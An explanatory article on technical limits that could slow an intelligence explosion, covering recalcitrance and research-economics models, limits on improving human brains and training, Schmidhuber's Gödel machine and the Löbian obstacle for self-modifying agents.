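# Technical limits on self-improving intelligence and how they would slow an intelligence explosion

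## What recalcitrance is and how it shapes an intelligence explosion

Recalcitrance is the amount of effort it takes to increase a system's intelligence by one unit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this sense in *Superintelligence* (2014). Recalcitrance matters most in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better version or successor, which then does the same. If each improvement makes the system better at finding the next, AI progress could accelerate and sustain itself, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. High or rising recalcitrance would slow the explosion and might prevent it altogether.

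The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the term "recalcitrance". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

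I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out the size of each improvement and the effort it requires, though he thought the conclusion unquestionable. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the successor designs one that is 1 per cent better, the next improvement is 0.1 per cent, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, but the total gain is only about 11 per cent.

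In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much extra thinking a system gets back when it puts its thinking into larger, faster or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, compounds steadily, much as the world economy does, if k is slightly above 1, and explodes if k is well above 1. The pile was not evidence about minds, and Yudkowsky left the actual returns as an open problem.

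### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom put the same question into one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It comes from the project's engineers, from the rest of the world and, increasingly, from the system itself. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point where the system begins to supply most of the optimization power. Past the crossover, any gain in the system's intelligence also increases the optimization power available for the next gain.

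Bostrom judged recalcitrance to be fairly high for most ways of improving human minds and organisations, but saw reasons why it might be low for machines. Programmers can copy and edit software far more easily than anyone can alter a brain. AI might remain below human level only because one insight is missing, in which case finding it would take the system well past that level at once. A machine that learned to reason before it had read much could then absorb a large library in weeks. And if a program ran on modest hardware, its owners could buy more hardware to run extra copies or faster ones.

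In *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, laid out the argument in ten steps and did not think it held. One step is that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A commenter in the discussion challenged the point about the unread library, asking why a machine that could read so well would not have read most of the internet before reaching the human level.

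That objection has held up. Developers trained language models on internet text from the start, so much of this reserve went into reaching present ability. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the supply of such text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. Cheap hardware is not sitting unused either, since the leading companies already spend a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The other half of Bostrom's case, about effort, has grown stronger since 2014. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems do research at expert level for about what today's systems cost to run, one developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands the leading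 companies now employ.

How much that effort achieves depends on the shape of the recalcitrance curve. Suppose a system is past the crossover and its effort equals its intelligence, I, which starts at 1. This model ignores outside help and uses arbitrary units of time.

| Recalcitrance | Rate of change | Intelligence at time t | At time 0.9 | At time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/I | I² | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | no value: infinite at time 1 |
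| constant at 1 | I | eᵗ | 2.5 | 148 |
| rises as √I | √I | (1 + t/2)² | 2.1 | 12 |
| rises as I | 1 | 1 + t | 1.9 | 6 |

If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel, and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is singular, meaning that intelligence in the model passes every finite level before a fixed date. No one expects a real system to do this, because some part of the model would have to fail first.

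Small differences in the recalcitrance curve take time to have a noticeable effect. If recalcitrance rises very slowly, as the tenth root of intelligence, then intelligence at time 1 is 2.6, compared with 2.7 in the exponential case, a gap too small to measure in practice. By time 5 it is 58, compared with 148, and the gap keeps widening.

In Bostrom's worked example, roughly constant outside effort has been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, about the historical pace of computing, which implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. If that pattern continues, the first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and the modelled capacity becomes infinite at 18 months. The weak point is the assumption of constant effort. In computer hardware, as in agriculture and drug development, people sustained the pace of progress only by substantially increasing research labour, so recalcitrance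 in those fields cannot have fallen as steeply as 1/I.

### Rising recalcitrance, and the missing unit

The computer scientist Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, pressed the opposite case. Benthall let both effort and recalcitrance grow in a straight line with intelligence:

dI/dt = (a·I + b) / (c·I + d)

Once I is large, b and d hardly matter and the rate settles at a/c. Growth is then linear, and on Benthall's reading there is no explosion. Recalcitrance likely rises because a system takes the easy improvements first and then has to search harder for the rest. Bostrom's book does discuss rising recalcitrance, contrary to what Benthall wrote. It says that diminishing returns often occur and argues that increased effort might more than make up for them. But the algebra does show how much the conclusion depends on the shape of a curve that nobody had measured, and Benthall's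 straight line is no better supported by measurement than Bostrom's hyperbola.

Benthall then tried to replace guesswork with an analysis of prediction, a skill that every improving system would need. An ideal predictor starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by Bayes's rule. A system can get closer to this ideal by computing the update more accurately, until the result is exact, and it can compute faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot use intelligence to pick better priors, because the analysis defines intelligence as learning from data. The remaining way to improve is to get better data, which the system must collect from the outside world, where it does not control how much time and resources that takes.

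Benthall does not say how far today's systems are from the first two limits. Exact Bayesian updating takes far too much computation for most realistic problems, so working systems approximate it, and those approximations could be close to perfect or very far from it. The point about data is stronger. AI agents can quickly test changes to AI software, but Chan and colleagues think that advances in fields such as biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive evidence from the physical world.

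Bostrom's equation could not have settled the dispute, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Bostrom called the equation only qualitative for that reason, and Benthall made the same complaint. How recalcitrance appears to change depends on the scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, as measured by the odds of beating a given opponent, so the programs' underlying strength grew exponentially. If steady effort had produced those gains, recalcitrance would be constant on the Elo scale and falling on the strength scale.

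Exponential growth becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale, but singular growth, which passes every finite level by some date, remains singular. The choice of what to count as intelligence also matters. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. A machine that thinks the same thoughts faster is not obviously more intelligent.

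### The version from research economics

Economists who study AI progress mostly sidestep the problem by measuring software efficiency, A: how much AI work a given amount of computing power yields. They borrow a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here L is research labour and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda), normally at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Two teams may chase the same idea, or one may have to wait for the other, so twice the staff produce less than twice the progress. With λ at 0.5, doubling the staff speeds up progress by only 41 per cent. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 1, the same staff improve the software at half the percentage rate once it is twice as efficient.

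If L stays fixed, growth slows as A rises. AI labour changes this, because L no longer stays fixed. Hold the stock of computing hardware constant at C and let AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C × A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. This produces a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms, data and code, with no additional hardware or human staff. Economists usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1, though A keeps rising. Chan and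 colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with substantial uncertainty.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and each doubling of A takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the infinitely many that follow take about seven more years in total, so growth is again singular. If the two exponents are swapped, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. However, r alone does not determine the speed. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes only 7 per cent less time than the one before, and the whole series, including the first year, takes about 15 years.

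The economists' equation matches Bostrom's if λ is 1 and A is counted as intelligence. Recalcitrance is then constant when β = 1, rises as I when β = 2, and falls as 1/I when β = 0. Economists measure the effort needed to improve A by one per cent, while Bostrom measures the effort needed to add one unit, which is a smaller and smaller percentage as the system improves. With β at 0.5, ideas are therefore getting harder to find in the economists' sense while recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense is falling. So evidence that research is becoming harder does not by itself rule out an explosion, because β also has to be large enough to outweigh λ.

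Not everyone uses r for the ratio λ/β. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the equation for A's absolute rate of change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls that exponent γ and uses r for λ/β, while Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write their condition as a sum. When AI labour can fully substitute for computing power, all of these conditions have a threshold of 1 and put any given case on the same side of it, but the values differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5 on the usual definition and 1.2 on Ord's.

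Ord points out that the model also leaves out improvements in capability. Growth in A is an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and a million copies of a competent researcher may never have the idea that a better researcher would. Since AI systems could work on becoming more capable as well as more efficient, Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a less optimistic model, in which progress accelerates only if the returns from efficiency and the returns from capability are both above 1.

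### Ceilings, rising costs and minimum delays

The exponent β describes how improvements get harder to make, but a technical limit can also act as a ceiling or a minimum delay. Rising difficulty slows progress from the first improvement onward but never completely stops it. In Jones's model, A keeps growing slowly forever even when β is very large.

A ceiling is a level that the system cannot pass, however much effort goes in. Benthall's perfectly accurate update is one. Ord lists several more, including chaotic systems that even an ideal reasoner could not predict and the possibility that the best neural network falls far short of the best algorithm for the same hardware. A ceiling may have almost no effect until the system is close to it. In the singular case in the table, intelligence reaches 1,000 times its starting level at time 0.999, so a ceiling slightly above that level would leave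 nearly the whole explosion intact. A ceiling's effect depends mainly on its height, which is usually the hardest thing to find out.

A minimum delay is a lower limit on what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Any such limit rules out singular growth, however much each generation improves. Growth can still be fast, since a system limited to doubling its abilities every three months would improve sixteenfold in a year. But a delay can also slow growth greatly, as in Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear pile. The first pile, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If they had all emerged at once, the same k would have doubled its output every tenth of a second.

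Some obstacles act in more than one of these ways. A shortage of training data causes rising costs while developers can still buy or generate more, and it puts a ceiling on any skill that the data they can obtain don't record.

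## Human minds: what limits the improvement of natural intelligence

Humans are the only general intelligence with a long history of trying to improve their own minds. They have tried schooling, mental exercises and drugs, and some researchers propose selecting embryos by their genes. Bostrom judged recalcitrance to be fairly high for most of these methods. Some of the reasons are specific to living tissue, but others might apply to anything that learns, including machines.

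Human history is an incomplete test of self-improvement. Yudkowsky points out that people gained enormously from farming, science and computers but could not use those gains to build larger brains, faster neurons or better neural circuitry. They improved their tools and institutions, but each generation was born with much the same brain as the last.

### Why a bigger brain eventually stops helping

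Making the brain larger seems to be the simplest way to improve it, up to a point. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) estimates that point using measurements from monkeys, apes and humans. The main obstacle is wiring. When brain volume doubles across these species, the grey matter, which contains the nerve cells and their local circuits, roughly doubles too, but the white matter, which consists of long fibres between regions, increases by a factor of about 2.4. White matter takes up 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 per cent of a human's, and it would fill about half of a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres.

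If every unit in a network connects to every other, U units need U × (U − 1) connections, so 10 units need 90 and 100 units need 9,900. Brains have far fewer, because each unit connects to a smaller share of the others as the total rises. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others, and that a signal crosses about two synapses going from one module to another. Even so, a human brain has about six times as many long fibres as a rhesus monkey's, but only three times as many processing units.

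Longer fibres also take longer to carry a signal. Thick, well-insulated fibres conduct faster, and the fastest cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. But they take up more room, which pushes the regions further apart. Folding the cortex shortens the distances, though tighter folds leave less space for fibres to pass in and out. Energy limits neurons to firing an average of perhaps seven times a second. Heat and fuel supply alone would probably not stop growth until the brain was at least ten times its present size, so wiring and signal delay would limit growth first.

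Hofman then extended these trends to hypothetical brains. As brain size increases, the cortex and its fibres take up a growing share of the volume, leaving a smaller share for subcortical parts such as the cerebellum and brain stem. In the model, the subcortical volume grows until the whole brain reaches 3,575 cubic centimetres, then shrinks, and disappears at about 8,750. Hofman takes 3,575 cubic centimetres as the size with the most processing power, because a larger brain would have more cortical neurons but be less able to integrate their work.

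In modern humans, whose brains are about 1,400 cubic centimetres, subcortical volume is roughly two-thirds of that maximum. The model uses subcortical volume as a stand-in for processing power, so a brain two and a half times as large would be only about 50 per cent more powerful. An older model by Cochrane and colleagues, which Hofman cites, puts the best brain size at about twice the present one and places humans 20 to 30 per cent below the optimum.

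Neither figure measures intelligence. Hofman's calculation also assumes that the brain's basic design stays the same, so the increasing difficulty and eventual ceiling it describes apply only to that design. Design seems to matter a great deal. Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, notes that some birds use tools and predict one another's behaviour with brains that weigh less than 10 grams. *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, had a smaller brain than a chimpanzee but made tools as advanced as those of relatives with brains three times as large.

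### What mental training improves

If the brain cannot easily grow, mental training might still make better use of it. The most popular target has been working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Working memory correlates strongly with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so researchers hoped that training working memory would also raise fluid intelligence.

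*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels et al., 2023) describes three experiments with the n-back task, in which participants follow a stream of items and say whether each one matches the item n places earlier. As a participant improves, n increases. In the pioneering experiment, people who trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days then did better on intelligence tests than people who did no training, and those who trained longer gained more.

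Two later experiments used stricter comparisons and did not reproduce the gain. One gave some participants a version of the task that never got harder, so that they too thought they were training. After 20 days, the group with the real training had improved by 44 per cent on the task but did no better than the others on an intelligence test. The other experiment compared n-back training with practice at visual search. Over 20 sessions both groups improved at what they practised, but neither did better than the other on fluid intelligence. The n-back group's scores fell on six of the eight tests.

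A meta-analysis of 87 studies by Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found the same pattern. It measured gains in standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread of scores:

| What the researchers tested | Gain from working-memory training |
|---|---|
| The trained task, or one very like it | about 0.8 |
| Other working-memory tasks | about 0.3 |
| Reasoning, reading, arithmetic and other abilities related to intelligence | under 0.1 |

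A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would be 1.5 IQ points, and even that may be an overestimate. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* examines the small positive effect that the meta-analysis found for nonverbal ability in adults. The five largest results behind that effect came from groups of fewer than 20 people. In four of the five, the comparison group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose. Going without training should not make people worse at reasoning, so much of the apparent gain is probably noise.

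Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, extended the negative result to video games, music, chess and exercise games. They combined 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants and found that training improved closely related skills (near transfer). The average effect on loosely related skills (far transfer) was 0.12 standard deviations, and it fell to zero once they allowed for unpublished studies and kept only trials that also gave the comparison group an activity.

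Their opponents think a single average is the wrong summary. In 2019, 48 researchers in the field argued that each type of training is different and should therefore produce its own pattern of benefits. Gobet and Sala reply that this claim can be tested, and that results vary between programmes no more than they would by chance. This is a good answer for the programmes in their data, but it does not cover much longer training. The two failed n-back experiments involved only 10 to 12 hours.

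School raises intelligence test scores, but slowly. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found a gain of about 1 to 5 IQ points for each additional year of education. Psychologists still disagree about whether school improves general ability or specific skills that the tests use.

Another experiment by Hagemann and colleagues suggests why training one component does so little. They gave 60 people a standard reasoning test while a second task occupied part of their working memory. Occupying the part that directs attention lowered the reasoning scores but explained only 15 per cent of the variation in them, compared with 40 per cent when the main test measured working memory itself. Reasoning depends on other abilities as well as working memory, so improving one component does not necessarily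 improve reasoning overall.

### Evolutionary trade-offs and embryo selection

Drugs also tend to improve only some mental abilities. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu, 2014) reports that methylphenidate, a treatment for attention disorders, improved long-term memory in healthy people but did not reliably improve attention. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, improved rested adults' performance on some tasks, did not improve it on many others and occasionally made it worse.

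In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), Hills and Hertwig explained results like these by evolutionary trade-offs. Many mental traits work best at a middle level, so a drug that helps a distracted person concentrate may make a focused person too rigid. Strengthening one ability can also weaken another. If natural selection has already found a good balance, most simple changes will make it worse.

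Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this idea into a test. Anyone proposing an enhancement should ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Sometimes the answer is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which was a large burden when food was scarce and is a small one now. Caesarean sections have loosened the birth canal's limit on the size of a baby's head.

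In other cases, people want something that natural selection never rewarded, or have tools that it lacked. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests that fairly small changes to the brain might greatly improve formal mathematics, because human ancestors faced little selection for that skill. If nothing like this explains why evolution has not already made a proposed change, the change probably has a hidden cost. Drugs that reduce the need for sleep are a doubtful case, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists do not fully understand what else it does. Trade-offs therefore make the brain's existing balance hard to improve on, but they do not set an upper limit on intelligence.

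Embryo selection would change the genes a person starts with. A couple using in vitro fertilisation would have several embryos tested and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed that the predictions for one couple's embryos vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The average gain over a random choice is then:

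| Embryos to choose from | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

Selecting the best of 100 embryos instead of the best of 10 adds about 7 IQ points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 5.5, so each further point takes many more embryos than the last. Real predictions would be less accurate than this calculation assumes. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the genetics of 2016 and 2017, puts the upper bound for the best of ten at about 9 points.

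Larger gains require selection over more than one generation, which is slow. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add less than 65 IQ points. At 25 years per round, this would take more than a century. They also considered making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, which would allow several rounds of selection in a laboratory without waiting for each generation to grow up. Even then, the last generation would need about two decades before it could do research.

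### Chollet's argument that intelligence cannot grow alone

All these methods work on the individual brain. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued in a 2017 essay that the main limit on intelligence lies outside the brain. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the essay passage by passage in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

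In Chollet's view, a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few difficult problems to practise on. People with exceptional IQs today do not have equally exceptional power. Most human ability is in books, tools and institutions, and it will take a whole civilisation to build a superhuman AI. Such an AI could not design its successor alone, just as a single person could not. Chollet added that civilisation has long been improving itself, but only linearly, because whenever one part improves, others become bottlenecks.

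He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky's reply is that the real world contains only some of those problems, and they have patterns. He gives the example of Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of another head at

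(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule starts with no information about the coin and can learn any fixed bias, whereas a program that always answers 73 per cent is right only about coins with that bias. But the rule cannot detect that heads and tails are alternating, which a person sees at once. Some learners are therefore more general than others in the world as it is, and the theorem gives no reason to think that humans are the most general possible.

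On culture, Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs some experience but denies that it must need decades of it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with no human games to study, became far better at Go than any person after three days of playing against itself. The example applies less well to research, because the rules of Go determine who has won, while research results can seldom be judged so reliably. Language models are a better test. They got much of their ability from human culture, as Chollet's argument implies they would, but they absorbed in months what people had taken centuries to write. Depending on culture therefore did not make them slow learners, though they will need a new source of knowledge once they have used up the old one.

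Yudkowsky's strongest objection is that Chollet's reasoning would also rule out the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also have bodies, environments and companions, but even the cleverest cannot come close to building a rocket. Since all humans have nearly the same brain design, the differences between them are weak evidence of how capable other designs could be.

Chollet's point about science is stronger. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames badly run human institutions, but does not show that they are the cause. Rising recalcitrance would also produce steady progress from a growing number of researchers. But linear progress in science does not show that every self-improving system grows linearly, as Chollet claimed, and the exponential growth of the world economy is a clear counterexample.

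### What human evolution shows about returns to better brains

Yudkowsky argues that evolution shows no sign of recalcitrance rising steeply on the way to human intelligence. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, even though energy used by the brain is unavailable to the rest of the body. When a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with less energy, natural selection should favour a smaller brain if more thinking would bring little benefit or more neurons would produce little extra thinking. The saved energy could then go to other parts of the body, such as the immune system. Brains instead grew over the course of human evolution, so better circuitry must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

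Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and about 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, so the later improvement took less time than the earlier one.

One objection is that natural selection may have acted more and more strongly on brains, which would hide a rise in difficulty. Yudkowsky answers this with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, and in a population of N this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs about 600 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 6,000 generations. So if the benefit of each improvement had fallen sharply, brain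 evolution would have nearly stopped.

This argument's measure of benefit is surviving offspring, an imperfect guide to thinking ability. If people strongly preferred clever mates, for example, a small mental advantage could have had a large effect on reproduction. Yudkowsky also accepts that the returns may have levelled off recently. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so the limit on head size does not fully explain why human brains stopped growing.

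Flight and echolocation evolved several times, and changes to a few regulatory genes seem to account for much of the growth of the human brain. Arold argues that other species should therefore have evolved human-like intelligence too if it were usually an advantage, and proposes that its social, emotional and environmental disadvantages normally outweigh its benefits. Yudkowsky instead takes the absence of rivals to humans as evidence against diminishing returns, since other species should have caught up with a leader whose progress was slowing. They disagree about whether intelligence is usually an advantage, but on either account the step from ape to human does not look technically difficult.

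The evidence also extends only to the human level. The best argument that intelligence could improve further rests on the limits of natural selection. Natural selection can reach a design only through intermediate forms that are useful in themselves, which is why freely rotating wheels are so rare in living things. Engineers can plan a whole design, so they may find improvements that natural selection could not. Human evolution is therefore evidence against a steep rise in recalcitrance below the human level, but only weak evidence against one above it.

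### Which limits belong to biology

*Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling et al., 2021) lists several ways in which brains are more limited than computers. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres per second, while signals in computers approach the speed of light. A person can't copy a learned skill into another brain, but a developer can copy a trained program to any number of similar machines. Developers can also add memory and processors to a computer, which nobody can do to a brain.

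| Limit on human minds | How it acts | Would it apply to a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the skull and birth canal | ceiling | no |
| Two decades of growing up | minimum delay | no, though training a successor takes time |
| Each person learning from scratch | minimum delay | no, because developers can copy the result |
| Wiring and signal delay | rising cost, then a ceiling | yes, at a different scale |
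| Energy use | rising cost | yes |
| Trade-offs between abilities | rising cost | partly, since a machine can have more parts |
| Training that helps only similar tasks | rising cost | possibly |
| Need for information from outside | rising cost or delay | yes |

Signal delay affects any system with parts in different places, and the faster the system runs, the smaller it has to be for the delay not to matter. A nerve impulse takes about a millisecond to cross a brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine as slow as a brain could be the size of a country. But a processor that completes a billion steps a second finishes one step in the time light takes to travel 30 centimetres.

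Brains are more energy-efficient than computers. Korteling and colleagues note that a brain uses less power than a light bulb, while a supercomputer of comparable performance needs enough to supply a village. Machines can compensate by drawing more power, but an animal that has to find its own food cannot.

People who practise a memory task get better at that task, and a machine that improves its score on a fixed set of problems might likewise get better only at those problems. Whether the gain spreads to other problems depends on how the machine learns, which experiments on human brains cannot show.

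## The Gödel machine: what a system can prove about its own improvements

A program that rewrites its own code needs a way to tell improvements from mistakes, and the strictest way is to require a mathematical proof. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was useful. The design is theoretical, but it raises the practical question of how much slower a system would improve if it could not always know which changes were improvements.

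### How the machine would work

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world, not necessarily well, for example by steering a robot. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for proofs that some rewrite of the machine's code would help.

The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it takes as true. They describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also define the machine's utility, a number for how well it is doing, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. Time spent searching for proofs counts as a cost. The machine then works as follows:

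1. The searcher tries out many short programs that write proofs. Every line of a proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, so an invalid step cannot get in.
2. One of these programs also writes a candidate rewrite of the machine's code.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to the candidate at a stated time gives higher expected utility than keeping the present code and searching on.
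4. If it finds one and the stated time has not passed, the machine hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in step 3 accounts for later rewrites. The value of searching on includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher would find later, so the machine passes over a mediocre rewrite if waiting would yield more utility. The comparison also includes later rewrites that the new code would make. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows directly: if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for another one. The machine may even replace its definition of utility, but only if the replacement scores better by the old definition, so it cannot raise its score just by redefining utility.

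The machine does not have to calculate either utility exactly. If a candidate doubles the speed of part of the searcher and takes only a moment to install, there may be a short proof that the gain outweighs the installation time.

### What the machine would miss

Schmidhuber conceded that the machine would miss some useful rewrites. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some useful rewrites therefore cannot be proved useful, and the machine must ignore them even if it has unlimited time. In some specially constructed environments it would never prove any rewrite useful. A real machine must also ignore every rewrite whose proof takes more time or memory than it has.

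The time needed to find proofs is probably the tighter limit. In Schmidhuber's initial searcher, a proof-writing program's share of the running time falls exponentially with its length. If the programming language has ten instructions, a 20-instruction program gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs a million steps to write its proof, the search takes roughly 10²⁶ steps, or about three years on a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second. Each extra instruction multiplies the time by ten.

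The machine could speed up the search by reusing parts of earlier proofs or by installing a better searcher, but it would have to find the first useful proof with its original, slow searcher. Schmidhuber left open which theorems designers should build in to make a practical machine. AI systems have since become far better at finding proofs, which makes the search faster, but someone still has to describe the real world precisely enough for a proof to apply to it.

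Schmidhuber argued that these limits should not worry anyone, because if a rewrite cannot be proved useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is the weakest part of the case, since programmers constantly improve software by testing changes they have not proved useful. A Gödel machine can reason about probabilities, so it might prove that a well-tested change will probably help. But its axioms must then assign starting probabilities to different environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that these starting probabilities are arbitrary, which makes a proof about the outside world no more reliable than a statistical estimate.

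Schmidhuber later worked on designs that do not rely on proof. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2013) assumes that a real system never has enough knowledge or computing power to behave optimally, and requires only its best effort. The prototype learned to hold a spoken dialogue by observing people. Later self-improving programs, such as the one in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber), use testing instead of proof.

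### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that acts only when it has proved that the action will achieve its goal runs into trouble when it tries to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms and logic. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

1. The agent cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, it would gain little by building the successor.
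2. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action will achieve the goal, the action really will.
3. Since both use the same logic, the agent has to prove, within that logic, that whatever the logic proves about such actions is true.
4. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, blocks this step. A system can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X itself.

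*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system cannot prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" unless it can already prove the statement. The agent can therefore get the guarantee only for statements it can already prove, and it does not need the guarantee for those.

The simplest case is a false statement such as 0 = 1. A proof of "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is also a proof that the system never proves 0 = 1, which means it is consistent. Gödel had already shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends the result from 0 = 1 to every statement the system cannot prove.

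An agent can approve a successor that uses a suitably weaker logic, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But each generation could then prove less than the one before.

Researchers have found partial ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces the claim that a statement is true with the weaker claim that the agent is entitled to assert it. It also lets a successor agent think but not act, which a self-modifying program could implement by putting some of its code off limits. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) relaxes the rules for belief. Its agents never believe contradictions, but they do not always know whether they know something, and Löb's theorem cannot be derived within the logic. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a program that makes revisable estimates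 instead of proofs could plausibly trust its own estimates, though this has not been proved.

The obstacle would slow an intelligence explosion more if AI systems or their developers insisted on proof. A developer can test a successor's abilities on a large set of problems and accept a small chance of error. The successor's goals are harder to test, because no set of tests covers everything it might do once it is more capable and in new situations. An AI system or developer that required proof that the goals would survive might have to stop, unless it was willing to continue on good evidence and risk that the evidence was misleading.

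### A program that is good only if the evaluator rejects it

Dropping the requirement for proof does not entirely remove the difficulty. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider any automatic evaluator, whether a proof checker, a set of tests or an AI reviewer. The evaluator receives the current program p and a proposed replacement q, always finishes, and accepts or rejects q. Ideally it would accept every improvement and nothing else.

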